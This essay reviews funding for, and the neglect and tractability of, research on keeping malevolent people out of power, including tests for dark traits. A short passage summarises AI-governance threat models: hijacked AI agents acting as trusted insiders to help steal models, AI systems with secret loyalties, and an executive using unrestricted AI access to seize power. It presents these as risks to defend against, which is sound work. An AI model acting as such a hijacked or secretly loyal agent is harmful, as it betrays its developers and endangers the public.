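Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit with far more money than CLR, and it names malevolent people as a concern. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and took its present name in early 2025. It funds CLR, which has advised on its grants in the past.

Macroscopic Ventures describes itself on Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures* page as making up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined. The money goes to AI, animal welfare and "societal long-term risks", which include fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors. The EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its grants alone at around $30 million in 2025.

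Neither figure shows how much went to work on malevolent people. The forum entry describes the aim as reducing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and gives compute governance and information security as example methods. Compute governance means controlling who can get the large numbers of computer chips that advanced AI needs, and information security means protecting AI models and the secrets behind them from theft. Both are related to work on malevolent people, but most people in either field do their work for other reasons.

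There is a good argument for spending the money this way. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that measures aimed at AI appear to achieve more than political and social reforms. It includes compute governance and information security among these measures because they make it less likely that fanatical or malevolent people get hold of transformative AI. A funder who agrees might be very concerned about malevolent people and still never pay for a study of them. Macroscopic's stated focus is therefore good evidence that it is concerned about the problem, but weak evidence that it has made grants dedicated to it.

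The past grants named in the forum entry fit this reading. They went to CLR, the Institute for Law and AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems. None of these works mainly on malevolent people. But the list is short, and a small grant to a psychologist or historian might not appear on it.

Earlier versions of the EA Forum entry listed Macroscopic's equity as about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets it could not easily sell. By July 2022 its assets were around $200 million, less than half the September figure. Because its wealth changes this quickly, the value of its holdings at one moment is not a reliable guide to its grant budget.

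This matters again because Macroscopic invested in two of the earliest funding rounds of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in a record offering. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand in the hope of large donations from Anthropic's shareholders.

Macroscopic is not known to have said publicly how the offering will change its giving. How much it still owns is also unclear, because it may have sold shares since investing, and new funding rounds usually reduce earlier investors' percentage stakes. Before the offering, its 14-person team already expected to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead", according to a description on Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*. If even a small part of the extra money went to dedicated work, it could exceed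 everything spent on the subject so far.

A few people have held roles at more than one of these organisations. According to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*, Torges launched CLR's fellowship programme and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants as managing director of Macroscopic. He has been a CLR trustee since 2023 and is one of the three managers of the CLR Fund. He now works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

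Budgets for related work can be much larger. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to continue work against AI-enabled coups, study digital rights and the governance of space, and bring more people into these fields. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI, and a malevolent person might well lead one. The $3.9 million was a target, not money received, and only part of it was for work on coups.

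### The larger funders of AI safety

Three other funders pay for much of the research on AI risk and could have supported work specifically on malevolent people. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives large grants to organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn to make. The Long-Term Future Fund often supports individual researchers, which would suit this subject because its main writers have worked alone or in small teams.

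There is no clear sign that any of the three has made a dedicated grant. This result is weaker than the one for the CLR Fund, because many grants from the three aren't tied to a specific project. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,610,178 for "general support" of SeedAI, a nonprofit that can spend the money on anything within its purpose. The list also includes $500,000 for a leadership training programme at Speculative Technologies. Such training might affect who gains influence over technology, but nothing in the grant's title suggests that the trainers screen anybody for dark traits.

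The Survival and Flourishing Fund sorted its 2025 grants by two themes, fairness and freedom. The figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) add up to about $34.3 million:

- $18.91 million for applications that targeted neither theme
- $10.71 million for applications that targeted both
- $3.6 million for fairness alone
- $1.11 million for freedom alone

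Work on preventing tyranny could fit in the freedom category, and perhaps in fairness too. But a group can defend freedom without studying the personalities of those who threaten it, so the categories are more useful for finding related work than work specifically on malevolent people.

Some grants from the Long-Term Future Fund are private. One commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) discussed 52 recipients who might not want their grants made public. This is a particular problem here because researchers who study malevolence in living leaders would have good reason to want privacy.

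Funders can also support dedicated work through grants to another organisation. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both supported CLR. Some of the money CLR paid Althaus to write about malevolent leaders may have come from donors who list no grants on the subject. A complete search would have to trace each general grant through the recipient's accounts, which rarely show the cost of a single essay.

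### An estimate of yearly spending

Most of the sums are missing, so the best way to estimate dedicated spending is from the time the publications took and the cost of that time. Among independent researchers funded by the CLR Fund, Nandi Schoots received £9,060 for three months, equivalent to about $45,000 a year, and Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 for a year of full-time research. An employee costs more, because an employer also pays for an office, software and administration. CLR's 2025 budget was about 1.8 times its budget for staff pay, pensions and national insurance. At that ratio, a researcher on $81,000 would cost about $146,000.

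A low estimate can therefore use $50,000 for each year of one person's time, and a high estimate $150,000.

The table gives a range, in months, for the time spent on each publication. These ranges are assumptions, based where possible on what the writers have disclosed. The table includes Callum Hinchcliffe's short 2023 post on how dangerous malevolent actors would be in the governance of AGI, because the post is on the EA Forum page about the subject.

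| Publication | Low (months of one person's time) | High |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 essay | 6 | 18 |
| *What is malevolence?* | 8 | 27 |
| Buhler's post and its sequel | 1 | 3 |
| Essays by Harris and Diao, and Hinchcliffe's post | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 54 |

The high figure for *What is malevolence?* assumes that Althaus worked on it full-time from mid-2023 until October 2024, about 15 months, and that the other writers and assistants contributed a combined year of work. Althaus may have had other duties, so the true figure is probably lower. Some of the writers may have worked unpaid, but the estimate includes a cost for their time.

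The work cost between about $71,000 (17 months at the low price) and $675,000 (54 months at the high price), which averages $14,000 to $135,000 a year over the five years from 2020 to 2024. No dedicated publication is known since October 2024, so visible spending in 2025 and 2026 may have been close to zero.

This leaves out unpublished work and unannounced grants. Macroscopic is the most likely source of both, because it names the subject and does its own research on what to prioritize. If 3% of its $30 million in grants for 2025 went to dedicated work, that would add $900,000. The 3% is a guess, but a much larger share would be hard to reconcile with how little work has been published. At $150,000 each, $900,000 would employ six full-time researchers, and only eight people are known to have written a dedicated piece since 2020.

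A reasonable range is therefore about $14,000 to $1 million a year. The lower part is based on actual publications, but nearly everything above $135,000 depends on the guess about Macroscopic. The top of the range happens to equal the $1 million that 80,000 Hours staff assume goes to any problem they have not searched thoroughly.

The uncertainty matters for comparisons between problems, because the two ends of the range are almost four points apart on the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness. Even so, the subject is very neglected anywhere in the range if only direct effort counts.

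Total philanthropic spending on AI safety is far larger than any of these figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, much of which supports work on AI, is only part of that total and doesn't include Coefficient Giving's spending. Dedicated spending of $1 million would equal about 3% of that round, $135,000 would equal about 0.4%, and the bottom of the range would equal 0.04%.

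## The view that the problem was overlooked

The simplest explanation for such small sums is that few people have considered the problem. On this view, work on malevolent actors has stayed small for reasons unrelated to how much good it could do. If so, the next researchers should find easy gains, because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. An extra $135,000 a year would at least double the spending behind the known publications.

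Althaus and Baumann come closest to making a full case that the problem was overlooked. They ask why so few people have tried to develop manipulation-proof tests when the benefits could be enormous. Part of their answer is that such tests are difficult and expensive to develop, which is a doubt about the work itself rather than evidence that it was overlooked. But they also think that people trust their own judgement of character too much and that organisations can profit from ruthless members. They add that governments seldom test candidates for high office on anything, including intelligence and knowledge.

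They found similar gaps elsewhere. In 2020 the UK Biobank, a very large medical research project, recorded thousands of facts about its participants, including their favourite coffee and cereal, but did not rigorously measure dark traits. Most sperm banks recorded a donor's height, attractiveness and health but not callousness or cruelty. These omissions seem to come from habit, though some may have a practical reason, since a prospective donor is unlikely to admit to cruelty on a form.

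### Confidence in judging character

People who believe they can recognise a bad character see little need for a test. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler is the best-known mistake of this kind, but Truman also believed that Stalin "could be depended upon". Althaus and Baumann caution that politicians may say such things to strengthen an alliance, whatever they privately think. Edgar Snow's 1937 book *Red Star over China* gave Western readers a flattering picture of Mao, and Bernard Shaw, Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir were among the many intellectuals who praised authoritarian leaders.

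These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the misjudgements that ended in disaster. Plenty of contemporaries suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin. According to Althaus and Baumann, the problem was that these suspicions never became common knowledge. Without objective evidence, others could dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risked reprisals.

Better evidence comes from studies that compare how people rate themselves with how others rate them. *What is malevolence?* cites three:

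| Study | Who rated whom | Trait | Correlation with self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malesza and Kaczmarek (2020) | Peers rated 266 participants from two German universities | Callousness | 0.46 |
| Malesza and Kaczmarek (2020) | The same | Exploitativeness and entitlement | 0.16 |
| Szabó and colleagues (2023) | 264 subordinates rated 91 leaders in Germany and Hungary | Psychopathy | 0.26 |
| Uzieblo and colleagues (2022) | Women rated their male partners in 259 couples | Manipulativeness | 0.32 |

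A correlation of 0.32 means one set of ratings accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The couples had been together for six years on average, and the women tended to rate their partners as less psychopathic than the men rated themselves. If people who share a home disagree this much, an interview panel will probably do no better. Narcissists may even have an advantage, since they tend to make a charming first impression.

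However, the correlations measure disagreement, and some of the error may be in the self-ratings. A colleague who thinks a leader is ruthless may be right even if the leader denies it. The studies also don't show that people are overconfident. Showing that would require asking the raters how sure they were.

Althaus and Baumann also give reasons to doubt that the problem has gone unnoticed. They note that voters already care about honesty and trustworthiness, and that people are quick to see political opponents as malevolent while overlooking the misdeeds of their own side. They suggest that the main obstacle may be a lack of reliable measures of malevolence and people's overconfidence in their own judgement, rather than a lack of awareness.

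### Organisations that gain from ruthless members

A company or political party may have good reason not to look for dark traits. Althaus and Baumann suggest that psychopathy and narcissism could help someone negotiate, motivate employees or win public approval. A 2010 study by Babiak and colleagues, cited in *What is malevolence?*, found that psychopaths in business managed people poorly and got bad reviews from subordinates, but communicated well and sometimes got high appraisals from supervisors. Since supervisors usually decide on promotions, such a person could keep being promoted even as subordinates suffered.

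Voters may make a similar choice. Experts rate politicians with autocratic tendencies as higher in dark traits than other politicians, and many of those politicians won a majority of the votes. Althaus and Baumann note that the experts may be biased. Some voters may also support such a leader despite these traits.

This is a better explanation of why companies and parties don't screen their leaders than of why charities don't fund research. Grantmakers concerned about the long-term future gain little from a ruthless chief executive at another organisation, although a charity that depends on one rich donor may prefer not to ask about the donor's character. The explanation is also a reason to doubt that gains would be easy, because if the organisations that most need a test don't want one, a researcher could spend years developing a good test that nobody uses.

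### Stigma

*What is malevolence?*, by Althaus and others, argues that people are too reluctant to consider that someone they know may have strong dark traits, partly because they feel it would be unkind. This is especially hard for people who think of malevolence as all or nothing, because to them suspecting someone means condemning the whole person. The paper recommends thinking in probabilities. Someone might estimate a 30% chance that a colleague has high levels of these traits and take sensible precautions, without permanently judging the colleague's character.

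Stigma also makes people hide their own faults. If others treat every dark trait as unforgivable, people have more reason to lie about their motives, even to themselves. One narcissist, who discusses the condition publicly under a pseudonym, reported hiding it from a therapist for two years out of shame.

There is some evidence that stigma has affected the research. *What is malevolence?* avoids publicly judging most living people and instead studies how common the traits are in the population. But there are also good reasons for this caution, because a false accusation can ruin an innocent person. Psychologists have still published hundreds of studies on dark traits, and more than two million people have taken a dark-trait test online. Stigma seems to discourage discussion of particular people much more than research on the traits themselves.

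### Academic backgrounds and moral views

Effective altruists may have missed the subject because few of them were trained to think about personality. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* covered 2,513 effective altruists just before the first essay on malevolence appeared. Of the 1,916 who gave the subjects they had studied, a majority had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, with economics third and philosophy fifth. A movement with many programmers would naturally consider the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend before it considered the makers' character.

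The survey is only indirect evidence for this. It covers effective altruists in general, not just those who worked on AI, and the people who answered may not be typical. The published summary also does not include how many of them had studied psychology. Still, a shortage of psychologists would help explain why the CLR Fund has made no clear grant on the subject, since its managers can only fund people who apply.

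Althaus also suspects a shortage of social skills. Workshops on recognising malevolent people would have to teach participants to endure social conflict, which Althaus thinks most effective altruists are arguably not good at.

Moral outlook may matter too, because people focused on suffering give the most weight to the worst scenarios. Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours article about lasting totalitarianism put the chance of one regime permanently ruling the whole world at about 1 in 30,000. In a comment on the article, Althaus was more worried about a totalitarian or fanatical regime controlling part of humanity's future. Althaus thought the chance of a regime controlling a substantial part of the future and causing astronomical suffering might be more than 1%, and that this matters much more to people focused on suffering than to people who mainly want a flourishing future.

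If, for example, a cruel regime controlled a fifth of the future and the rest went well, someone who mainly wants a flourishing future would still get most of it. But that fifth could contain nearly all future suffering, so the outcome would be much worse by the standards of someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering.

The number of suffering-focused effective altruists is uncertain. In the 2019 survey, 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but this includes people who care equally about happiness and suffering. Even if suffering-focused people are few, their scarcity would only partly explain the neglect. CLR, which has a suffering-focused outlook and perhaps the strongest reason to continue the work, funded the first essay and then turned to other subjects. Someone who works on something else because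 they give less weight to suffering has not overlooked the problem.

If Althaus and Baumann are right that keeping malevolent people out of power is good on almost any moral view, the small number of suffering-focused people can't explain why everyone else has done so little about the problem.

### Malevolent people within effective altruism

*What is malevolence?* was written partly by people who became interested in the subject after dealing with "highly narcissistic and Machiavellian EAs" (effective altruists). They had also known others whose genuine wish to do good made their malevolence harder to recognise at first.

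They name only one effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once a major donor to the movement. He was already in prison for fraud. Someone who worked with him has called him narcissistic, and several people who know him well find it plausible that he has "deficient affective experience", a reduced capacity for emotions such as guilt and empathy. The writers say concerns about his dark traits came to light only after he had done a lot of damage.

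They give two reasons why effective altruism might attract such people. Communal narcissists take pride in being exceptionally caring, and a questionnaire that measures the trait includes the statement "I'm the most altruistic person I know." They could be strongly drawn to a movement that promises to help its members do far more good than other people. People with psychopathic traits also tend to be more willing to harm some people to benefit others, which some forms of utilitarianism permit, and many effective altruists are utilitarians. The writers still think that most effective altruists probably have lower levels of dark traits than the general population.

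They conclude that nobody should treat a person's beliefs or choice of cause as a guarantee of good character. They recommend treating people with dark traits compassionately and acting firmly to keep them out of power, without assuming that they will change. This advice matters in a movement whose members often trust one another because they share goals. A funder may check a stranger's references carefully but not those of someone who has spent years working on the same problems.

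These experiences are hard to weigh because, apart from Bankman-Fried, the people involved are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the stories, and the writers don't say how many there were. They also fit poorly with the view that the problem was overlooked, since they drew some researchers to it. FTX's collapse in November 2022 gave effective altruists a vivid example. All the dedicated publications except the 2020 essay appeared in the next two years, so the scandal may have helped prompt them, but none is known to have appeared since.

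### Leaders in lists of AI threats

AI governance may also have overlooked the problem, because lists of people who could misuse AI often focus on outsiders and lawbreakers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists criminal groups, state-sponsored groups, politically motivated hackers, insiders and automated actors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) covers people who use AI agents to do harm or hijack other people's agents. A hijacked agent inside an AI company could act as a trusted insider and help attackers steal its models. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a laboratory head who uses their full authority to give the company's own AI harmful orders.

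Other work does include such people. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden flaws and secret loyalties in AI systems, rates nation-states as the most likely attackers but adds that "Executive insiders warrant particular scrutiny." *Position* (2026) identifies governments and the companies that build AI models as the main possible malicious actors, because they could use methods for controlling AI behaviour to censor people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's newest system and begin using it to gain power.

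These five works are a small sample, but they show that AI governance researchers have not overlooked powerful insiders. The works pay much less attention to these insiders' character. *AI Integrity* does consider why employees might turn against their company, such as over a grievance or an ideology, and *Position* sorts actors by their powers, resources and reach. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the executive can seize power because nobody is overseeing the project, and an executive with an ordinary personality could do the same.

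Leaving character out may be deliberate, because a security team can decide who has access to a model and record what they do with it without judging anyone's personality. This would explain the neglect but not necessarily justify it.

Senior people in effective altruism have also raised the subject. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that a head of state with "really bad values" would not necessarily become nice after gaining power through AI. Karnofsky thought many such problems were not getting enough attention. His remarks support the claim that the area is neglected, but they make it unlikely that the major funders had never thought about it.

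### Why neglect is not enough

Bad ideas also attract few people, so 80,000 Hours staff treat neglect as a good sign only when others ignore a problem for bad reasons. The forum post *Neglectedness is not enough* makes a similar point and adds that a problem is probably hard if it remains unsolved even though an established field would quickly reward someone for solving it. Employers would want a personality test that clever liars couldn't beat, so the lack of one is better evidence that the problem is hard than that people overlooked it. The overlooked-problem view is more convincing for questions about who might gain permanent power through AI, because until recently few academics would have advanced their careers by answering them.

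Neglect also does not guarantee that extra money will do more good. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns are not enough to ensure this. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a neglected problem solves 0.1% of it, while the fiftieth million spent on an equally important but crowded problem solves 1%. Even if returns are falling on both problems, a donor does ten times as much good by giving to the crowded one.

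Returns may even rise at first. *A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post about animal welfare by saulius, describes finding issues that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. The writer initially saw this neglect as an advantage but later recognised a disadvantage too, since anyone who starts on a new cause must first build up the basic knowledge. Much of the work on malevolence so far has been of this kind, settling definitions and collecting figures from psychology. This helps explain why the early essays produced few practical results, and it means that the next researchers would not have to start from nothing.

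Althaus, who has done the most dedicated work on malevolence, warned in a forum comment against going "all out on neglectedness". Althaus wrote that neglected topics tend to be intellectually interesting and appeal to contrarians, and admitted having been too attracted to worldviews that promised a lot of impact. The examples were creating universes in a laboratory, cooperation between agents who can't communicate, and how ordinary people judge the value of different populations. Malevolence was not among them, so the comment does not retract the 2020 essay, but the warning does apply to the reasoning behind the view that the problem was overlooked.

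In another comment, about malevolence itself, Althaus said he had become more pessimistic about elaborate technological solutions and more optimistic about ordinary ones, such as investigative journalism, support for whistleblowers and training in how to recognise and respond to malevolent people. Many journalists already investigate powerful people, so the best opportunities may be in a more crowded area than one would guess from the small number of essays.

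The field's small size is not enough to justify more work. People who hold this view also need evidence that those who knew about the problem and left it alone, including CLR and its grant managers, did so for reasons other than the merits of working on it. They also need to name specific projects that could succeed and that nobody is already doing.

The kind of work that would help also depends on why the problem was neglected. If the main cause is that people trust their own judgement too much, training and publicity would probably achieve more than another survey of dark traits. If the cause is a lack of psychologists, funders could recruit some. If companies avoid tests because ruthless managers make them money, more research alone will not persuade them to change.

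## The view that little can be done about it

Even if people have overlooked a problem by accident, it is a poor use of money if effort makes little difference to it. Clare Harris, who co-wrote *What is malevolence?* and uses the forum name Clare_Diane, favours more research on malevolent people. But she ranked a possible lack of tractability first among reasons for pessimism, ahead of low public acceptance and the lack of evidence about which methods work. Althaus and Baumann also concede that many of their proposals face serious technical challenges. Most of those proposals need a test that a clever liar cannot fool.

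### Questionnaires

The most thorough way to assess psychopathy uses institutional files, which prisoners have but powerful people usually don't. According to *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (2025), an assessor who uses the Psychopathy Checklist needs these files, special training and an in-depth interview. Psychologists developed shorter questionnaires partly to avoid this work, but anyone can lie on a questionnaire.

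König and colleagues, cited in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (2024), estimated that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good points. *Testing personality in student selection* (2025) reports on a pooled analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once when the result mattered to them and once when it didn't. Applicants scored moderately higher when the stakes were high.

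Faking changes the order of the candidates, and therefore who gets selected, because some exaggerate and others don't, as *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) explains. It would do less harm if everybody exaggerated by the same amount, since the order would stay the same. In a test for dark traits, someone who admits to enjoying a fist-fight would score worse than a sadist who denies it.

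Employers can warn applicants that they will check the answers and disqualify liars, as the Canadian Armed Forces does. In several studies cited in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (2023), such warnings reduced faking by 30 to 50%, but in others they had much less effect. Warnings would probably work worst in tests for malevolence, because an employer can check a claim about a past job but not a claim to dislike cruelty.

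Even honest answers reveal little about what a particular person will do. Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024), in *Dark personality traits and deception*, gave 751 volunteers the 28-statement dark tetrad questionnaire and then 20 number puzzles, allowing 30 seconds for each. The volunteers reported how many they had solved, and the best performers could win one of ten €10 prizes. The last seven puzzles had no solution, so the researchers classed anyone who reported solving more than 13 as a liar.

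The 74 liars scored higher on average than the others on all four dark traits, but the two groups overlapped too much for any score to work as a cutoff. The highest psychopathy scores came from 5.4% of the liars and 0.9% of the others, so a cutoff there would have caught about four liars and six people who had not lied, and missed about 70 liars. The lies were small and carried no risk, and a few "liars" may have miscounted. The volunteers had no reason to hide their traits on the questionnaire, but a candidate for high office would.

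Psychologists have also tried disguising tests for dark traits. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, put the questions into a computer game set on a space base, where players chose how to respond to a series of situations. The researchers wrote 15 situations, but only five passed their checks.

Among 395 workers in Spain, scores on the game correlated only modestly with scores on the dark tetrad questionnaire, from 0.19 for psychopathy to about 0.4 for sadism. The game accounted for 1 to 3% of the variation in self-reported job performance and misconduct. The questionnaire did better. Its sadism score correlated with misconduct at 0.37, compared with about 0.2 for the game.

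This comparison favours the questionnaire, because the workers also reported their own misconduct and none of them had a job at stake. Navas and colleagues think the game may be harder to fake, but acknowledge this needs more research.

The result fits a pattern that William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research was on this problem, described in a comment on Jamie Harris's *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024). Measures that are harder to fake tend to have more random error, so the easily faked ones often predict an individual's behaviour better, despite their bias. McAuliffe had expected behavioural tests and analysis of people's writing to help a great deal, but became much more pessimistic. Getting a clearer result might require collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online.

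### Reports from other people

Candidates may not describe themselves honestly, so Althaus and Baumann suggest asking their peers and former associates, or hiring private investigators. They also point out that a malevolent person may have charmed these witnesses, and could bribe or manipulate them.

Witnesses are also least reliable on the traits that matter here. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) describes research in which people agree more about easily observed traits, such as extraversion, than about traits that imply a moral judgement. Two acquaintances also tend to agree with each other more than either agrees with the person's own account, but they could both be wrong, because the same charm may have fooled them.

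Narcissism may be easier to notice. In *How Do People Conceptualize Narcissism and Narcissistic Individuals?* (2025), participants rated the agreeableness of narcissistic acquaintances at about 24 on average and that of selfless ones at about 77. More narcissistic participants rated narcissists very slightly more favorably. But participants were rating people they already considered narcissistic, so the study can't show how many narcissists go unnoticed.

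Some evidence suggests that adults can report callousness in children. According to *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* (2024), when callousness was measured with one common questionnaire, trouble recognising other people's emotions was more evident in children whom parents or teachers rated as callous than in those who rated themselves that way. With other questionnaires, the children's own answers were also linked to this trouble. Much less is known about dangerous adults. *In the I of the beholder* (2024) notes that few researchers have compared observers' ratings of highly psychopathic people with how those people see themselves.

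Parents also have less to fear from a child than staff have from a powerful boss. Clare Diane at first dismissed reviews in which colleagues rate a manager, because the manager might work out who complained and take revenge. A charming narcissist may have devoted followers whose praise hides the complaints. After another commenter objected, she accepted that such reviews could be useful for assessing people who are not yet powerful, if the raters are truly anonymous and whoever reads the reviews understands dark traits. Organisations would therefore need to collect them early in people's careers.

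A background check relies more on records than on opinions, but it can also fail. Clare Diane's reply to Harris cites a paper arguing that investigators missed warning signs about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American intelligence secrets in 2013.

### Brain scans and pupils

Brain activity may be harder to fake than answers to questions or friendships. Althaus and Baumann suggest looking in the brain for signs of pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone sees another person or an animal in pain. Scanners cost between $0.3 million and $3 million each, which is a small sum for screening a few extremely powerful people.

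A bigger obstacle is finding the right people to study. To develop such a test, researchers need scans of people they already know to be malevolent, but most people with a diagnosis of psychopathy were diagnosed after committing a crime. A test developed on prisoners could partly detect poor self-control, and so miss the self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann fear most.

The same problem affects a cheaper method that Clare Diane wants researchers to explore. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing. The muscles that control this are not normally under conscious control. Some people have learned to change the size of their pupils, but she doubts anyone could do it fast enough to imitate a normal reaction.

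Clare Diane describes two studies. The first recruited 82 men from secure psychiatric hospitals in Britain and compared 25 who scored high on the cold, manipulative side of psychopathy with 27 who scored low. The high scorers' pupils widened less in the first two seconds. In the second, 73 male prisoners who had committed serious sexual or violent offences looked at emotional images, and those who scored higher for meanness had slightly weaker pupil reactions. Diane considers both studies too small to be useful on their own. All the men were patients or prisoners, so neither study can show whether the test would work on a successful politician.

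Some researchers do study people without a criminal record. Mielke, Neukel and colleagues (2026) looked for links between brain structure and dark traits in healthy men in *Common and distinct morphometric correlates of the Dark Triad traits*. This avoids the bias towards prisoners, but healthy volunteers may include few people with extreme traits. In her reply to Harris, Clare Diane rules out screening by brain structure alone because she expects too few of the people it flagged would be malevolent.

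### How often a test would be right

When a test flags people as malevolent, the share who actually are depends on how common malevolence is as well as on how good the test is. Suppose 1,000 people are candidates for powerful posts and 2% of them are malevolent, roughly the rate Althaus and colleagues give for clinical psychopathy or narcissism. A hypothetical test that catches 80% of the malevolent candidates and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 16 of the 20 malevolent candidates and 98 of the other 980. Only 14% of the 114 people flagged would be malevolent.

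| Situation | Malevolent people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 2% malevolent | 16 of 20 | 98 | 14% |
| Two independent tests, counting only people flagged twice | About 13 of 20 | About 10 | 57% |
| One test, but cheating cuts detection to 30% | 6 of 20 | 98 | 6% |
| One test, 10% malevolent | 80 of 100 | 90 | 47% |

A second test of the same quality makes a flag much more reliable, but about seven of the 20 malevolent people now go undetected. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, but a person who can charm an interviewer may have charmed the referees too.

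Cheating also makes a pass nearly uninformative. If the test detects only 30% of malevolent people, 14 of them pass and make up 1.6% of everyone who passes, compared with 2% before the test. If malevolent people are better at cheating than everyone else, a flagged candidate can even be less likely than average to be malevolent. With detection at 5%, the test would flag one malevolent person and 98 others, so a flagged candidate would be only half as likely as the average candidate to be malevolent.

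False alarms matter less to an employer who has plenty of good applicants. An employer who rejected all 114 flagged people could still choose from 886 candidates, of whom only four, or 0.45%, were malevolent. This would cut the risk of choosing a malevolent person by more than three-quarters, but 98 people would be rejected unfairly. A party with three serious contenders for its leadership can't turn people away so freely, and the founder of an AI company may never have competed for the job.

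The test in the table is also far better than any available test. If a test identified malevolent people only as well as the highest psychopathy scores identified liars in Rassin and colleagues' experiment, it would flag about ten of the 1,000 candidates. One of the ten would be malevolent, and the other 19 malevolent candidates would pass.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. If dark traits help people reach powerful posts, malevolence may be more common among candidates for those posts than in the general population, and a flag would be correct more often. But people who have risen that far may also be better at hiding those traits when tested.

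### Getting leaders to take a test

Governments already examine the character of people they trust with secrets. Before someone gets a top-secret clearance, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie detector. Althaus and Baumann think people would accept similarly intrusive checks for other posts with equally high stakes. In a reply to Harris, Clare Diane adds that officials in the United States, New Zealand and Australia already look for honesty and trustworthiness, which tend to be low in people with dark traits.

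The comparison is weaker for the people who matter most. A government can refuse to hire an analyst who won't take a test, but American presidents and members of Congress get access to secrets by being elected, without going through the clearance process. A dictator could abolish the test. An AI company founder who controls the board would have to order their own test. Organisations that adopt a test voluntarily may also be those whose leaders have least to hide.

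Voters could demand that candidates be tested for malevolence. Harris's essay mentions the idea of surveying the public about a law that would make candidates take such a test before an election and publish the result. Until such surveys exist, Clare Diane thinks it reasonable to be pessimistic about public acceptance. She also notes that pilots typically have a brain recording to look for signs of epilepsy before they can fly, so there is some precedent for such tests at work, although people regard epilepsy very differently from cruelty.

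Employers' past behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether they would use a character test. American companies gave around 1.7 million lie-detector tests to employees and applicants in 1985, despite doubts about the tests' accuracy, until a 1988 federal law banned most of them. Companies may therefore adopt a character test quickly, and lawmakers may then ban it. But few employers use the psychopathy questionnaires that already exist, so a better test might not change their habits.

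Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could use a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths. They also recognise that screening could discriminate against people for traits they cannot change, although employers already select people partly for innate abilities such as intelligence.

The US government has shown some interest in this kind of assessment. Althaus has noted that it collaborated on a National Security Edition of the SWAP, a method in which a clinician describes someone's personality. According to Clare Diane, the ordinary SWAP is mainly for clinical diagnosis, not for finding the traits that could endanger the long-term future.

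### The case for imperfect tests

Jamie Harris replies to these objections that a test need not be perfect to be useful. Harris points out that institutions already judge character in an indirect and disorganised way, so a new test only has to improve on that. If a small organisation used the test first, purely for information, its experience could encourage others to adopt it and researchers to improve it.

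The arithmetic gives some support to using test results only as information. A 14% chance of malevolence is too low to justify rejecting someone, but it is seven times the average and could justify a closer background check. The same flag from a test that is easy to cheat would raise the chance only from 2% to about 6%, and a manager who trusted a pass might skip other checks. Information-only use is therefore safest when managers count a bad result against a candidate but give almost no weight to a good one.

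Clare Diane agrees that self-reports are "(worse than) useless" for screening, but thinks they can still help in anonymous research, where people have less reason to lie. For screening, she would combine several measures that are hard to fake and whose errors are unrelated. Similarly, doctors diagnose epilepsy more accurately by combining brain-wave recordings with brain scans than by using either alone.

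She also points to the covert integrity tests that some police forces run on their officers. Tests like these are expensive, but only a few posts would need them. They may be the best existing model because they examine conduct directly. But a police force can test its own officers far more easily than anyone could test a head of government.

McAuliffe also objects that the subject isn't neglected. Personality and personnel psychologists have spent years trying to reduce faking, for example with questionnaires that make people choose between statements instead of rating each one. McAuliffe would welcome work on malevolence by academics with ordinary academic funding, but sees little value in effective altruists changing careers or redirecting grants for it. Clare Diane replies that the objection applies mainly to self-reports, and that measures people can't fake remain neglected. But the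 measures she considers neglected also have the least evidence behind them.

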